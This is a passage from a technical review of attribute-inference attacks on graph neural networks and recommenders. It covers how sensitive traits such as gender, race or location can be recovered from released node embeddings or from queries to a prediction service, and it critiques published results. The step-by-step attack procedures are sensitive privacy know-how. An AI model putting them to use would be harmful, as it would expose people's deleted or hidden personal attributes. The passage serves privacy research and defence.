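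Despite these objections, the warning that an adversary needs no access to a model still holds, at least when the two networks are similar. Separate GNNs trained on one Slovak province reached an average AUC of up to 0.73 on another, without any known sensitive values in the target network. But this is evidence for the threat in general rather than for Taipan's added components. Song and Palanisamy tested the individual components only on the German dataset, where removing the pretext tokens lowered the average AUC from 0.70 to 0.58 and removing the attribute clusters lowered it to 0.65. They also ran Taipan on debiased graphs and on synthetic graphs made with differential privacy, and it recovered some information from both.

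Some people were much easier targets than others. Taipan was more likely to infer all of a person's attributes correctly if they had many connections, especially in German and Pokec-z. In all four networks, it was also more likely to do so if their neighbours shared their values. The neighbour calculation suggests why. If each friend independently shares a person's value with probability 0.7, guessing the majority value among four friends is right 78% of the time, counting ties as coin flips. With 16 friends, it is right 95% of the time. Real friends are not independent, so each additional friend will help less, but well-connected people surrounded by similar people are still the most exposed when a network is released.

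An adversary cannot directly identify these people, because checking whether someone resembles their friends requires the hidden values. But the adversary can see how many friends each person has and how confident the attack is in each inference. Song and Palanisamy found that Taipan's correct inferences were concentrated where its confidence was high, so an adversary could use confidence to pick out the easier targets, much as Gong and Liu's attack did.

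## Inferring attributes from released node embeddings

A contractor who receives a platform's embeddings gets one row of numbers per user, with no column labelled "gender" or "age". U's row can still reveal the attribute U deleted, because the model computed the row partly from other people's data.

### What averaging puts into U's row

In the neighbour-value case, the platform has replaced U's value with a neutral 0.5 but kept everyone else's. Suppose a layer replaces each person's number with the average of their friends' numbers. U's friends have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, so U's number becomes 0.75. U's row now contains the same evidence that the neighbour calculation used.

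A second layer averages the friends' new numbers, which describe the friends' own friends. Suppose everyone has four friends. Each of U's three friends with value 1 has three other friends with values 1, 1 and 0, and the fourth has three others with values 0, 0 and 1. Counting U's 0.5, the first layer gives 0.625 to the first three friends and 0.375 to the fourth, and the second layer gives U 0.5625. That number doesn't depend on the friends' own values, so it would be the same if all four had hidden theirs. The second layer adds evidence from people U may never have met, including some whom the contractor may be unable to see. Real GNNs usually mix in each node's own vector at every layer, so U's final embedding can hold evidence from both U's friends and their friends.

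The evidence gets weaker with distance. If friends share a value with probability 0.7, as in the neighbour calculation, friends of friends share it with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Assuming that U's friends have no friends in common other than U, guessing U's value from whether U's number is above or below 0.5 is right 69% of the time after two layers, down from 78% after one. Many rounds of plain averaging would give almost everyone the same number, an effect called over-smoothing.

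Extra layers are not a practical protection, because they also ruin the model. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) measured membership inference against GNNs with different numbers of layers, trained on networks of scientific papers. Going from two layers to six lowered the attack's accuracy on a GCN by 8%, but beyond eight layers the models lost all their predictive power.

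In the own-value case, the second layer also brings part of U's true value back to U. U's value has a weight of one quarter in each friend's first-layer number, and so also in U's second-layer number, which is 0.6875 if U's value is 1 and 0.4375 if it is 0.

### Training a classifier on known users

A real embedding has many coordinates, and the adversary doesn't know which combination of them tracks the attribute. Duddu and colleagues let a classifier find it:

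1. Collect the embeddings of users whose attribute the adversary knows, for example from public profiles.
2. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the attribute from the embedding.
3. Give the classifier the target's embedding and read off its prediction.

The adversary doesn't need the model's weights or the friendship graph, but it does need comparable embeddings for the targets and the users whose attributes it already knows. Many embedding algorithms start from random numbers, so the coordinates from two separate runs have no fixed relation to each other. The simplest way to get comparable embeddings is to use one file that covers both groups.

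Song and Palanisamy call the attack's assumptions unrealistic, arguing that privacy rules keep an adversary from obtaining embeddings with matching sensitive attributes. That objection is reasonable when the adversary is an outsider, but weaker when it is the contractor, who already holds the file and can look up the attributes that half of the users publish.

Duddu and colleagues tested the attack on two social networks. A Facebook dataset had 4,039 users and 88,234 friendships, with gender as the sensitive attribute. A dataset from the music site LastFM had 7,624 users in Asian countries and 27,806 mutual follows, with location as the sensitive attribute (18 possible values). The embeddings came from DeepWalk and Node2Vec, neither of which is a GNN. DeepWalk takes random walks along the links and treats each walk as a sentence and each user as a word. It then applies a language-processing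 method that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Node2Vec does the same, but its walks can be biased towards staying near the starting point or moving away from it.

The table gives the F1 scores for three kinds of attack classifier.

| Embedding and target | Users known | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, Facebook gender | 30% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
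| Node2Vec, Facebook gender | 30% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| DeepWalk, LastFM location | 30% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Node2Vec, LastFM location | 30% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DeepWalk, LastFM location | 50% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Node2Vec, LastFM location | 50% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Knowing more users helped with location, mostly for the weaker DeepWalk embeddings. For gender, Duddu and colleagues report that it made little difference.

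The gender scores are nearly impossible to interpret because Duddu and colleagues used three classes (male, female and others) but do not state how they averaged F1 across them, and they give no score for guessing the most common class. Suppose 60% of users had one gender, 38% the other and 2% were in the third class. Guessing the most common class for every user would score 0.60 if F1 pools all users (micro averaging), 0.45 if it weights classes by size, and 0.25 if it weights them equally (macro averaging). A score of 0.57 to 0.61 could therefore mean that the attack learned a fair amount or nothing.

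The location result is much more convincing, even without a baseline. Node2Vec scored about 0.2 higher than DeepWalk on the same users when the adversary knew 30% of them. A classifier that had learned only the most common location would have scored about the same on both embeddings.

DeepWalk and Node2Vec compute embeddings from links alone, so this is the correlation-only case. The attack worked because people tend to follow others in the same place. Duddu and colleagues' definition of a privacy violation requires the adversary to learn something about a person's training record that other models trained on similar data would not reveal. The attack does not meet this definition because the training data contained no locations. Duddu and colleagues didn't try to infer each user's location by counting the locations of the user's contacts, so their scores do not show whether the embeddings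 revealed more than the links would have.

An adversary without the links may be able to recover some of them from the embeddings. In a separate experiment, Duddu and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct links from embeddings on a part of the graph that the adversary knew, then applied it to the rest. The network scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their embeddings, which is high when the two point in similar directions. On three citation networks, the AUC was 0.65 for Cora and Citeseer and 0.94 for Pubmed. In tests of individual links, however, accuracy was 91% for Cora, 93% for Citeseer and only 57% for Pubmed, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers do not explain why Pubmed has the highest AUC but the lowest accuracy, and the results are hard to reconcile. It is unclear how well a contractor could rebuild U's friend list this way, but withholding the graph does not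 keep it secret if the embeddings are released.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems offer better-measured examples. Liao, Zhao and colleagues trained GNNs on MovieLens-1M, where about a million ratings link 6,040 users to films (*Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, 2021). Each node's only input feature was an ID number. The GNNs learned to predict ratings and produced an embedding of 20 numbers for each user. The researchers then trained a small neural network to infer personal attributes from the embeddings.

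Without the defence that Liao and colleagues propose, the attack on gender reached an AUC of 0.71 with one type of GNN (ChebNet) and 0.73 to 0.74 with another (GraphSAGE). Always guessing the more common gender does not raise AUC, so this is clearer evidence than the Facebook scores. The attack's macro F1 was about 0.29 for age and 0.08 for occupation. MovieLens has seven age bands and 21 occupations, so guessing in proportion to how common each value is would score about 0.14 for age and 0.05 for occupation. The embeddings revealed a fair amount about age but very little about occupation.

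*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared LightGCN, a GNN-based recommender, with two recommenders that do no message passing. The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Guessing scores 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three. The table shows the results for undefended models on MovieLens-1M and on LFM-2B, a dataset of people's music listening.

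| Attribute | Guessing | Deep matrix factorisation | Neural collaborative filtering | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, MovieLens-1M | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Age in three bands, MovieLens-1M | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gender, LFM-2B | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Age in three bands, LFM-2B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The GNN leaked less than the other two models in every row that showed any leakage. Its averaging may have blurred the signal, but the models also differ in other ways, so the cause cannot be determined from this comparison. The results do show that message passing is not necessary for the leak. Any model that learns people's tastes well enough to recommend films may place men and women in somewhat different regions of the embedding space. The attack did no better than guessing where the embeddings held no usable trace of an attribute, as with age on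 LFM-2B.

These figures are for a well-informed adversary, since Feng and colleagues trained the attack on 80% of users and tested it on the remaining 20%. *FedAU2* (2025) assumes only about 20% of users are known to the adversary. It studies a federated recommender, in which users' devices train a shared model together, and the adversary can see the user embeddings at any point during training. The adversary might therefore collect many versions of U's embedding instead of one.

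Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEGO* that retraining a recommender from scratch after a deletion request, the usual remedy for unwanted training data, does not remove sensitive attributes from the embeddings, because those attributes are not explicitly in the training data. If U asked the platform to forget U's gender, the platform could comply completely without changing U's row.

Releasing only product embeddings avoids handing over a row for each user, but it still carries risk. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) tests whether an adversary can identify products from their language-model embeddings. It finds substantial leakage and shows that this can help re-identify users. An adversary can also infer attributes without embeddings. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers gender on MovieLens-1M from the lists of recommended films, with up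 to 76% accuracy. If the test users had the dataset's usual gender split, that is a modest gain over guessing that every user is a man, which would be right about 72% of the time.

Papers use conflicting names for this threat. Duddu et al. call access to embeddings white-box, Liao et al. call it black-box, and Feng et al. and Yu et al. call it grey-box. A "black-box" result from Liao et al. therefore provides little evidence about a service that returns only predictions.

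### Other people's rows

In the own-value case, removing U's row from the file still leaves U's value in the friends' rows. Suppose one of U's friends has three other friends, with the values 1, 1 and 0. After one layer of averaging, that friend's number is 0.75 if U's value is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0. A contractor who knows the other three values can work out U's by subtraction, without relying on homophily. The subtraction would be much harder with a real GNN.

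Liao and colleagues tested a version of this threat that they call a neighbourhood attack. The adversary tries to infer a user's attribute from the embedding of a neighbouring node instead of the user's own. They found that the attack achieved "nontrivial performance" on MovieLens-1M against a simple two-layer GNN with no defence.

In the MovieLens graph, a user's neighbours are films, so the adversary guesses a user's gender from the embedding of a film the user rated. The GNN never received anyone's gender, so the film's embedding cannot contain a record of it. The attack probably works because some films attract mostly men and others mostly women, and the embeddings reflect this. The experiment supports the general point that deleting U's row is not enough, but it does not test whether U's own value can be encoded in a friend's embedding and recovered from it.

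Liao and colleagues also tested nodes further away and found that these generally revealed less about the target. This is weak evidence about how quickly leakage falls with distance in a model without their defence, because they ran the test with the defence switched on and their sampling method sometimes picked a closer node than intended. The direction of the result does agree with the averaging example.

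### Pre-trained graph models and prompts

Developers increasingly train a graph model once on a general task and then adapt it to others, so one model may produce embeddings for people who were not in its training data. *Privacy Auditing of Multi-domain Graph Pre-trained Model under Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) finds that the embeddings from such models mainly reflect a node's features and local neighbourhood. A single embedding contains too little information to reveal whether the node was in the training data, so the paper's membership attack compares embeddings with one another. The paper does not test attribute inference, but features and neighbourhood are the information an attribute classifier needs.

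The best-known attack on pre-trained graph models is ProIA, which Wei, Fu and colleagues (2024) present in *Prompt-based Unifying Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*. A prompt for a graph model is a set of numbers that adjusts the node representations to suit a new task. Wei and colleagues argue that an adversary who has the parameters of a pre-trained model can design prompts that extract private information from a target model. They write that "even erased individual information can be extracted through prompting inference".

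Unlike the attacks above, ProIA uses the target model's predictions, not its embeddings. It first pre-trains a GNN to retain the important structure of the graph, partly by making it match small neighbourhoods with the whole graph. It then derives prompt features from this GNN and feeds them to the target model, whose outputs go to an attack classifier. The classifier splits the prompt features into several channels, each meant to represent a different hidden reason why people are connected, and uses them to infer the sensitive attribute.

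Wei and colleagues tested attribute inference on two datasets. In Bail, which covers 18,876 defendants in the United States, the sensitive attribute is race. In Pokec-n, the Slovak social network sample, it is region. The table compares ProIA with a plain attack that trains a classifier on the target model's ordinary outputs.

| Target model | Race, Bail: plain attack | Race, Bail: ProIA | Region, Pokec-n: plain attack | Region, Pokec-n: ProIA |
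|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.8% | 55.2% | 70.8% | 74.9% |
| GAT | 50.6% | 52.0% | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 53.0% | 52.6% | 70.9% | 74.9% |

They give no baseline for guessing the most common value, but their other figures make it possible to work one out. If a share $p$ of people have the most common value and a classifier assigns it to everyone, its accuracy is $p$ and its F1 score, weighted by class size, is

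$$\frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

On Pokec-n, the plain attack on GAT has an accuracy of 71.24% and a weighted F1 of 59.27%. On Bail, the same attack has an accuracy of 50.61% and a weighted F1 of 34.01%. Both F1 scores match the formula to two decimal places, so the plain attack almost certainly gave everyone in each dataset the same answer.

An attacker can therefore reach about 71% accuracy on Pokec-n without information about any individual. ProIA's best result there is about 7 percentage points higher, and its weighted F1 of 77% confirms that it no longer predicts the same value for everyone. On Bail, ProIA never beats the no-information baseline by more than about 5 points, and a pre-trained GCN without ProIA's special components does equally well (55.1%). The largest improvement that Wei and colleagues highlight, 18.5 points on LastFM, is for membership inference.

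Their broader claim about pre-trained models goes beyond these experiments. They did not erase anyone's data and then try to recover it. Their published procedure also trains the target model with the adversary's prompt features. They report that ProIA made the target overfit more in their membership tests. An adversary who can influence training in this way is much more powerful than a contractor with a file of embeddings or a customer who can only query a finished model.

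## Inferring attributes from a model's predictions

A customer of a prediction service sees a probability for each class but, unlike the contractor, no embeddings. Suppose the platform sells predictions of who will cancel a subscription, and a customer already knows that U cancelled. The customer can set U's hidden attribute to 1, then to 0, and check which value gives a higher predicted probability that U cancels.

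### The substitution attack

The procedure has four steps:

1. Complete U's record with one possible value of the sensitive attribute, leaving U's other features and edges as they are.
2. Submit the record and note the probability that the model gives to U's true label.
3. Do the same for every other possible value.
4. Choose the value that gave the true label the highest probability.

A yes/no attribute takes two queries per person, and a location with 18 possible values takes 18.

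The attack can work for two reasons. If U's record was in the training data, the model may have memorised it and may be more confident when given the same record again. Even a model that memorised nothing has learned how the attribute relates to the label in general. If people with the value 1 cancel more often, U's cancellation is evidence that U has the value 1, whether or not U's record was in the training data.

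The attribute has to be one of the model's inputs, and the adversary has to know U's true label and be able to submit a record of their own choosing, which is impossible if the service accepts only a username. In the correlation-only case, the adversary has no field to fill in and must instead train a classifier on the predictions for users whose attribute is public, as in the plain attack that Wei and colleagues compared with ProIA.

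The attack originated in medicine, where Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tried it on a linear model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, based partly on a patient's genes. The adversary knew a patient's stable dose and background and tried each possible genotype. This predicted the genetic markers up to 22 percentage points more accurately than guessing from how common each variant is. A model trained directly on the patients' data to predict the markers did only about 5 points better than the attack. The attack was 4 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of the gain came from the general link between genes and dose, and only a little from anything specific to those patients.

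### Rules for choosing a value

Researchers have proposed several versions of step 4. Let $z_t$ be U's record completed with the value $t$, let $y$ be U's true label, and let $y'_t$ be the label the model predicts for $z_t$. $V_y(z_t)$ is the probability the model gives to the true label, usually called its confidence. Suppose this confidence is 0.71 for $t = 1$ and 0.62 for $t = 0$.

The rule of Fredrikson and colleagues, in the form that applies to a classifier when only one attribute is missing, is

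$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{t}\ \Pr[t] \cdot C[y, y'_t]$$

Here $\Pr[t]$ is the fraction of the population with value $t$, and $C[y, y']$ is the proportion of records with true label $y$ that the model labels $y'$. The rule uses only the predicted label. With two classes, 0.71 and 0.62 both produce the prediction "cancels", so $C$ is the same for both values and the rule selects the more common one. If both values are equally common, they tie.

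Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned membership inference into attribute inference. The adversary submits each completed record to a membership test $O$, which returns 1 if the record appears to have been in the training data and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{t}\ \Pr[t] \cdot O(z_t)$$

The adversary picks the value that is most common in the population among those that pass the test. If the test is a cut-off on confidence, the result depends on the cut-off chosen. At 0.7, only the record with value 1 passes, so the adversary infers 1. At 0.6, both records pass, and the adversary again picks the value that is more common in the population. At 0.8, neither passes, and the rule gives no answer.

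Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, dropped the population frequencies and distinguished three cases. Writing $V(z_t)$ for the confidence in whichever label the model predicts, their rule is

$$\hat{s} = \begin{cases} \text{the only } t \text{ with } y'_t = y & \text{if exactly one value gives the true label} \\ \arg\max_t V(z_t) & \text{if several values do, choosing among those} \\ \arg\min_t V(z_t) & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

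The last line picks the value that gives the wrong prediction with the lowest confidence. For U, both values give the true label, so the rule picks 1.

They also designed an attack for adversaries who see labels without probabilities, such as the advertiser with a dashboard. The adversary collects the people for whom exactly one value of the sensitive attribute makes the model predict the true label, and assumes that value is correct. The adversary then trains a classifier on those people to predict the attribute for everyone else from their other features and their label. Because the attack does not use confidence scores, rounding them or adding noise to them does not stop it.

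### Weighting the confidence

None of these rules uses what U's other features and friends reveal about U. The version described by Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, does, by multiplying the confidence by the probability that an adversary would give each value without the model:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{t}\ \Pr[t \mid \text{what the adversary knows about U}] \cdot V_y(z_t)$$

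If the model's confidence is an accurate probability, this is simply Bayes' theorem, with imputation supplying the prior and the model supplying the evidence.

Suppose the customer also knows the values of U's four friends. The neighbour calculation gives a probability of 0.84 that U has the value 1. The two scores are

$$0.84 \times 0.71 \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.16 \times 0.62 \approx 0.10$$

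so the customer still chooses 1. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two scores gives a probability of about 0.86, so two queries have raised it by about two percentage points.

Based on U's friends, the odds are 5.4 to 1 that the value is 1. The model's output would change this answer only if its confidence that U cancels were more than 5.4 times as high with the value 0 as with the value 1. Even if that confidence were 1 with the value 0, it would have to be below about 0.18 with the value 1, so an attribute that only slightly affects the prediction will never change the answer.

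The model's predictions matter more to someone who has less information about U. If each friend shares U's value with probability 0.55, the neighbour calculation gives 0.60, and a confidence ratio above 1.5 would reverse the answer. A customer who knows nothing about U's friends starts from even odds, so the model alone decides the answer. But confidences of 0.71 against 0.62 give a probability of only 0.53 that U has the value 1. The unweighted rules give the same answer whether that probability is 0.53 or 0.99, which causes some of their failures.

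### How much the prediction depends on the attribute

Yeom and colleagues worked out when the attack does better on people in the training data than on others. They considered a model that predicts a number, with a yes/no attribute whose two values are equally common. Let $\tau$ be how far the prediction moves when the attribute switches, and let $\sigma$ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the model's errors, which follow a normal distribution. The adversary picks the value that puts the prediction closer to the truth, and is right with probability

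$$F\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An overfitted model has smaller errors on its training data than elsewhere. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 for people in the training data and 1 for everyone else.

| Movement in the prediction ($\tau$) | Accuracy, people in training data | Accuracy, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |
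| 6 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |

Being in the training data adds the most risk when the sensitive attribute has a moderate effect on the prediction. If the effect is very small, memorisation helps the attacker little, and if it is very large, the attack works on everyone, whether or not they were in the training data. In experiments on warfarin patients, the attack's advantage on training data grew as the model overfitted more. On Netflix ratings, where the inputs recorded whether a person had rated each of 17,769 films, no attack could effectively infer whether someone had rated a particular film.

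Mehnaz and colleagues say that attribute inference is not a realistic threat when a dataset has many attributes, because the prediction will depend very little on each. This is a fair expectation for an ordinary attribute, though not a general rule, since one input out of a thousand can still dominate. Message passing can reduce the dependence further, because a GCN averages each node's value with those of its neighbors. If everyone has four friends, U's own value gets a weight of one fifth in the first layer, and still one fifth in total after two layers of plain averaging. With 96 friends each, the weight is about 1%. A GNN's prediction for a well-connected person may therefore barely change when that person's attribute does.

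### What the tests on ordinary tables found

Attacks on models without graphs show how easily a high success rate can mislead. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the original rule to decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. Almost 60% of the time, it wrongly concluded that a person had watched pornography in the past year. When the service also published how many training records followed each path through the tree, the attack produced no false positives for people in the training data, though it was much less precise for others.

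Mehnaz and colleagues' main result concerns a decision tree that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. The adversary knows the person's income bracket and tries to infer whether they are married. Summing the counts reported for 35,222 people in the training data gives an accuracy of 70.3% for the three-case rule, compared with 52.1% for calling everyone single. They conclude that releasing the model gives an adversary a significant advantage.

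The same counts suggest a more mundane explanation: marital status is correlated with income, the label the adversary knew from the start. The attack answered "married" for 98.9% of people in the higher bracket and "single" for 99.1% of the rest. Someone who never queried the model and assumed that high earners are married and others are not would have been right for 70.1% of people, so nearly all of the attack's success came from this correlation. This fits another of the paper's findings, that the attack worked equally well on people outside the training data.

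The results of a smaller experiment look more like memorisation. It used a decision tree trained on 331 survey responses to predict how people like their steak, and the goal was to infer which of four age groups each person belonged to. For 75 people, the model predicted their steak preference correctly with only one of the four age groups, and the label-only attack gave the correct group for 72 of them. Across all 331, the three-case rule was right 47% of the time, against 28% for guessing the most common group. It is hard to see how steak preferences could reveal that much about age unless the tree had fitted individual people. But the sample was too small to leave anyone out of training, so there is no comparison with people the model hadn't seen.

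### Black-box attacks on a GNN

Olatunji and colleagues took the idea to graphs. Their target was a two-layer GCN, usually trained on 1,000 nodes. For each dataset they picked 100 target nodes at random, kept the same targets across experiments, and averaged the results over ten runs. The adversary knew either none or half of the sensitive values, and had either the true edges or a substitute KNN graph. They compared five attacks:

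| Attack | How it estimates the hidden values | Use of the target model |
|---|---|---|
| RI | Fills them in at random | None |
| RI-MA | Fills them in at random, repeatedly | Keeps values that give high confidence |
| FP | Feature propagation, once | None |
| FP-MA | Feature propagation, repeatedly | Keeps values that give high confidence |
| SA | A classifier trained on a shadow model's predictions | Feeds the target model's predictions to the classifier |

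FP is the imputation method described earlier, which fills gaps by repeatedly spreading known values along the edges. The two attacks ending in MA share one loop:

1. Fill in all the missing values, by propagation or at random.
2. Submit all the targets to the model and compute a confidence score for each.
3. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, fix that person's value permanently and reset the threshold. Otherwise lower the threshold by 5%.
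4. Repeat until every target has a fixed value.

With 100 targets, this takes at least 100 rounds of queries.

For yes/no attributes with no sensitive values known, the attacks that ignored the model did slightly better than their counterparts that used it, by at most 4%. With half of the values known, RI still slightly beat RI-MA, but FP-MA beat FP, by 21% on Cora, a citation network. The shadow attack did no better than guessing on any dataset. For yes/no attributes, the true edges gave the model-based attacks no advantage except on Facebook, and the KNN graph often worked better.

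The results for continuous attributes were less uniform. On LastFM, with no sensitive values known, RI-MA had the lowest error and FP-MA the highest. On PubMed, another citation network, FP-MA had the lowest error in every setting. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that, in general, black-box access reveals no more about either kind of attribute than estimating missing values does. But on both continuous datasets, an attack that used the model had the lowest error in at least one setting.

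### Problems with the experiment

RI-MA and FP-MA are weaker than simple substitution because the adversary doesn't know the true labels. The confidence score therefore measures how sure the model is of its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose the model gives "cancels" a probability of 0.71 when U's value is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. Someone who knows that U cancelled would reject 0, but an adversary using the confidence score would choose it, because the model is then 90% sure that U stays.

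The loop also compares the model's confidence across people instead of across the possible values for one person. If the model is 97% confident about another user with the value 1 and 96% confident with the value 0, the attack is likely to fix that user's value early, even though the attribute made almost no difference. Rossi and colleagues proved that propagation on a connected graph reaches the same result from any starting values. If FP-MA ran propagation to convergence, it would therefore propose the same value for U in each round until the attack fixed someone else's. The queries would mainly determine the order in which the attack fixes people's values, and the attack might never try the alternative value for U.

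The score itself is less refined than it appears. Olatunji and colleagues subtract the average probability of the other classes from the highest one, so that a near-tie between classes scores low. But probabilities add up to 1. If the highest is $p$ and there are $k$ classes, the score is

$$p - \frac{1-p}{k-1} = \frac{kp - 1}{k - 1}$$

which depends only on $p$. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get the same score as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, although only the first is a tie. The correction changes the scale but never the ranking.

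The shadow attack has a similar weakness. To train its classifier, the adversary labels predictions made with true attribute values as "correct" and predictions made with random values as "incorrect". A random yes/no value is right half the time, so about half of the examples labeled "incorrect" were made with the true value.

Feature propagation (FP) estimates each attribute only from known values of the same attribute. If the adversary knows none, FP spreads random numbers along the edges, and its guesses about a yes/no attribute are no better informed than RI's. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the result to the non-sensitive data already capturing most of the patterns, but neither method uses those data to estimate the sensitive attribute, except indirectly when similar features determine the KNN edges. This half of the experiment is better described as a comparison between guessing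 alone and guessing with queries. The queries didn't help, but that doesn't show how the model compares with good imputation. A gap of 4 percentage points would also amount to only four people out of 100.

**The printed algorithm takes differences.** Feature propagation should multiply the attribute column by the normalised adjacency matrix. The pseudocode instead multiplies it by $L = D - A$, the degree matrix minus the adjacency matrix. For U, this gives

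$$(Lx)_U = 4x_U - (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 4x_U - 3$$

The algorithm then sets values below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1. If U's random starting value is 0, the result is −3, which becomes 0, and if it is 1, the result is 1. U therefore keeps its starting value through every round, and the friends have no influence. If all four friends had the value 1, the algorithm would give U a 0 from either start. This may be a misprint, and the code behind the results may average correctly. But if the code ran as printed, FP was not a working imputation method and the central comparison fails.

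The 21% figure refers to two different comparisons. In the results, it is FP-MA's advantage over FP on Cora when the adversary knows half of the sensitive values. In the conclusion, it is the improvement in black-box attacks when the adversary knows half of the values instead of none.

The results for continuous attributes suggest why the second comparison would be unreliable. On LastFM, knowing half of the values cut RI's error by 51%. RI fills gaps at random, so knowing some people's values should not improve its guesses about others. Most likely, the average includes the known half, which has no error. Counted this way, the accuracy of a coin-flipping attack on a yes/no attribute would rise from 50% to 75% with no improvement in its guesses, which is more than enough to produce a gain of 21%.

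If the first meaning is correct, the result is the strongest evidence in the study that a GNN's predictions reveal something extra. This explanation is plausible on Cora, where the GCN overfitted, with 95% accuracy on training data and 78% on test data. On the other four main datasets, test accuracy was within 2 points of training accuracy or above it. But FP-MA also repeats the propagation many times and treats each fixed value as known in later rounds, which could improve the estimates even without the model's predictions. Comparing FP-MA with a loop that fixes people's values in random order, without querying the model, would separate the two explanations, but Olatunji and colleagues report no such comparison.

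The paper gives two different explanations for another headline result, a fall in error of up to 99%. In the results section, the fall comes from inferring two continuous attributes at once instead of one, while in the conclusion it comes from knowing the graph. Since propagation handles each attribute separately, a second missing attribute cannot help it estimate the first. A simpler explanation would be that the second attribute has a smaller range of values.

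**Few of the target attributes describe people.** Cora's nodes are scientific papers, and its 1,433 yes/no attributes record which words each paper contains. PubMed is similar, with 500 continuous attributes. A word's presence in a paper may be a convenient stand-in for a hidden attribute, but it is not sensitive, and there is no reason to expect words to correlate with citations the way age or religion correlates with friendships.

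Among the main datasets with yes/no attributes, this leaves gender on Facebook and age on Credit. Gender often has little homophily, as Zheleva and Getoor found among students, and the Facebook GCN had 1,406 input attributes. On Credit, the GCN predicted defaults with a test accuracy of 77%. About 78% of people in the dataset did not default, so a model that predicted "no default" for everyone would do as well. The average person also has 96 links. The predictions of such a model are unlikely to change noticeably with one person's age, so a failure to infer age from them is weak evidence about models that make better use of their inputs.

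As discussed earlier, the study is inconsistent about whether the 100 targets were training nodes, so it is also unclear whether the experiment could have detected memorised values.

**The hospital data give weak evidence that a model's output helps attribute inference.** In an appendix, Olatunji and colleagues repeat the attacks on Texas hospital records, using KNN to create edges because the data contain no real network. When the targets came from the same distribution as the training data and the adversary knew no sensitive values, RI beat RI-MA by 10%. When the model was trained on hospitals with few patients and the targets came from all hospitals, RI-MA did best, at 64.8%. RI-MA reached 66% with a model trained on the largest hospitals. The researchers conclude that a model's output can significantly improve attribute inference, contrary to their main message.

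They do not specify which attribute they inferred. In the version of these records that Jayaraman and Evans tested, always guessing the most common value is right for 62% of patients for gender and 72% for ethnicity. A success rate of 64.8% or 66% would therefore be slightly better than this baseline for gender and worse for ethnicity.

The study gives some reason to doubt that casually querying a GNN reveals much about a minor yes/no attribute. It doesn't show that a GNN's predictions are harmless, because it didn't test the attack most likely to succeed, which compares U's possible attribute values directly using U's true label.

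### Attacks since 2023

Recent research has mostly focused on other targets, and Song and Palanisamy (2026) say that attribute inference against GNNs remains underexplored. They classify both FP and FP-MA as imputation methods, which is reasonable for FP-MA if the queries mainly affect the order in which it fixes values.

They also doubt that query attacks are practical, arguing that privacy law requires companies to remove sensitive attributes before training and that repeated queries are expensive and easy to detect. The first objection is overstated. The GDPR allows exceptions even for its special categories of data, which don't include gender or age, so a platform may well train on both. The second objection applies to a loop with 100 rounds or an adversary who targets thousands of people, but a customer interested only in U needs just two queries, which would be hard to distinguish from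 ordinary use.

*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) examines GNNs that use language models to process the text attached to nodes. It runs six attacks that infer links, labels or membership. None infers a hidden input attribute, but one could still reveal a sensitive attribute of U if the model's label is itself sensitive, as when a platform predicts users' locations. In this node infiltration attack, the adversary adds a specially designed node to the graph, connects it to the victim and infers the victim's label from the model's predictions. On a social platform, the adversary could do this by opening an account and befriending U.

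*Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (2026) attempts the more ambitious task of reconstructing the private graphs used in training. Its adversary has data from the same distribution as those graphs and can obtain graph embeddings as well as predictions. The paper calls this black-box access, but a customer who sees only class probabilities could not carry out the version of the attack that uses embeddings.

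None of this work confirms or overturns the 2023 result. ProIA, the prompt-based attack from 2024, comes closer because it infers attributes from a GNN's predictions, but its adversary also influences how the target model is trained. Testing what an ordinary customer could learn would require running the weighted rule against a GNN that received the attribute as an input, both on people whose records were in the training data and on people whose records were not.

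## Measuring what the model adds to imputation

A customer who correctly infers U's attribute from a model's predictions might have reached the same answer from U's profile and friends alone. Jayaraman and Evans centered their study on this possibility. They used tabular data with no friendships, so an adversary without the model could use only each person's other attributes.

### Census and hospital records

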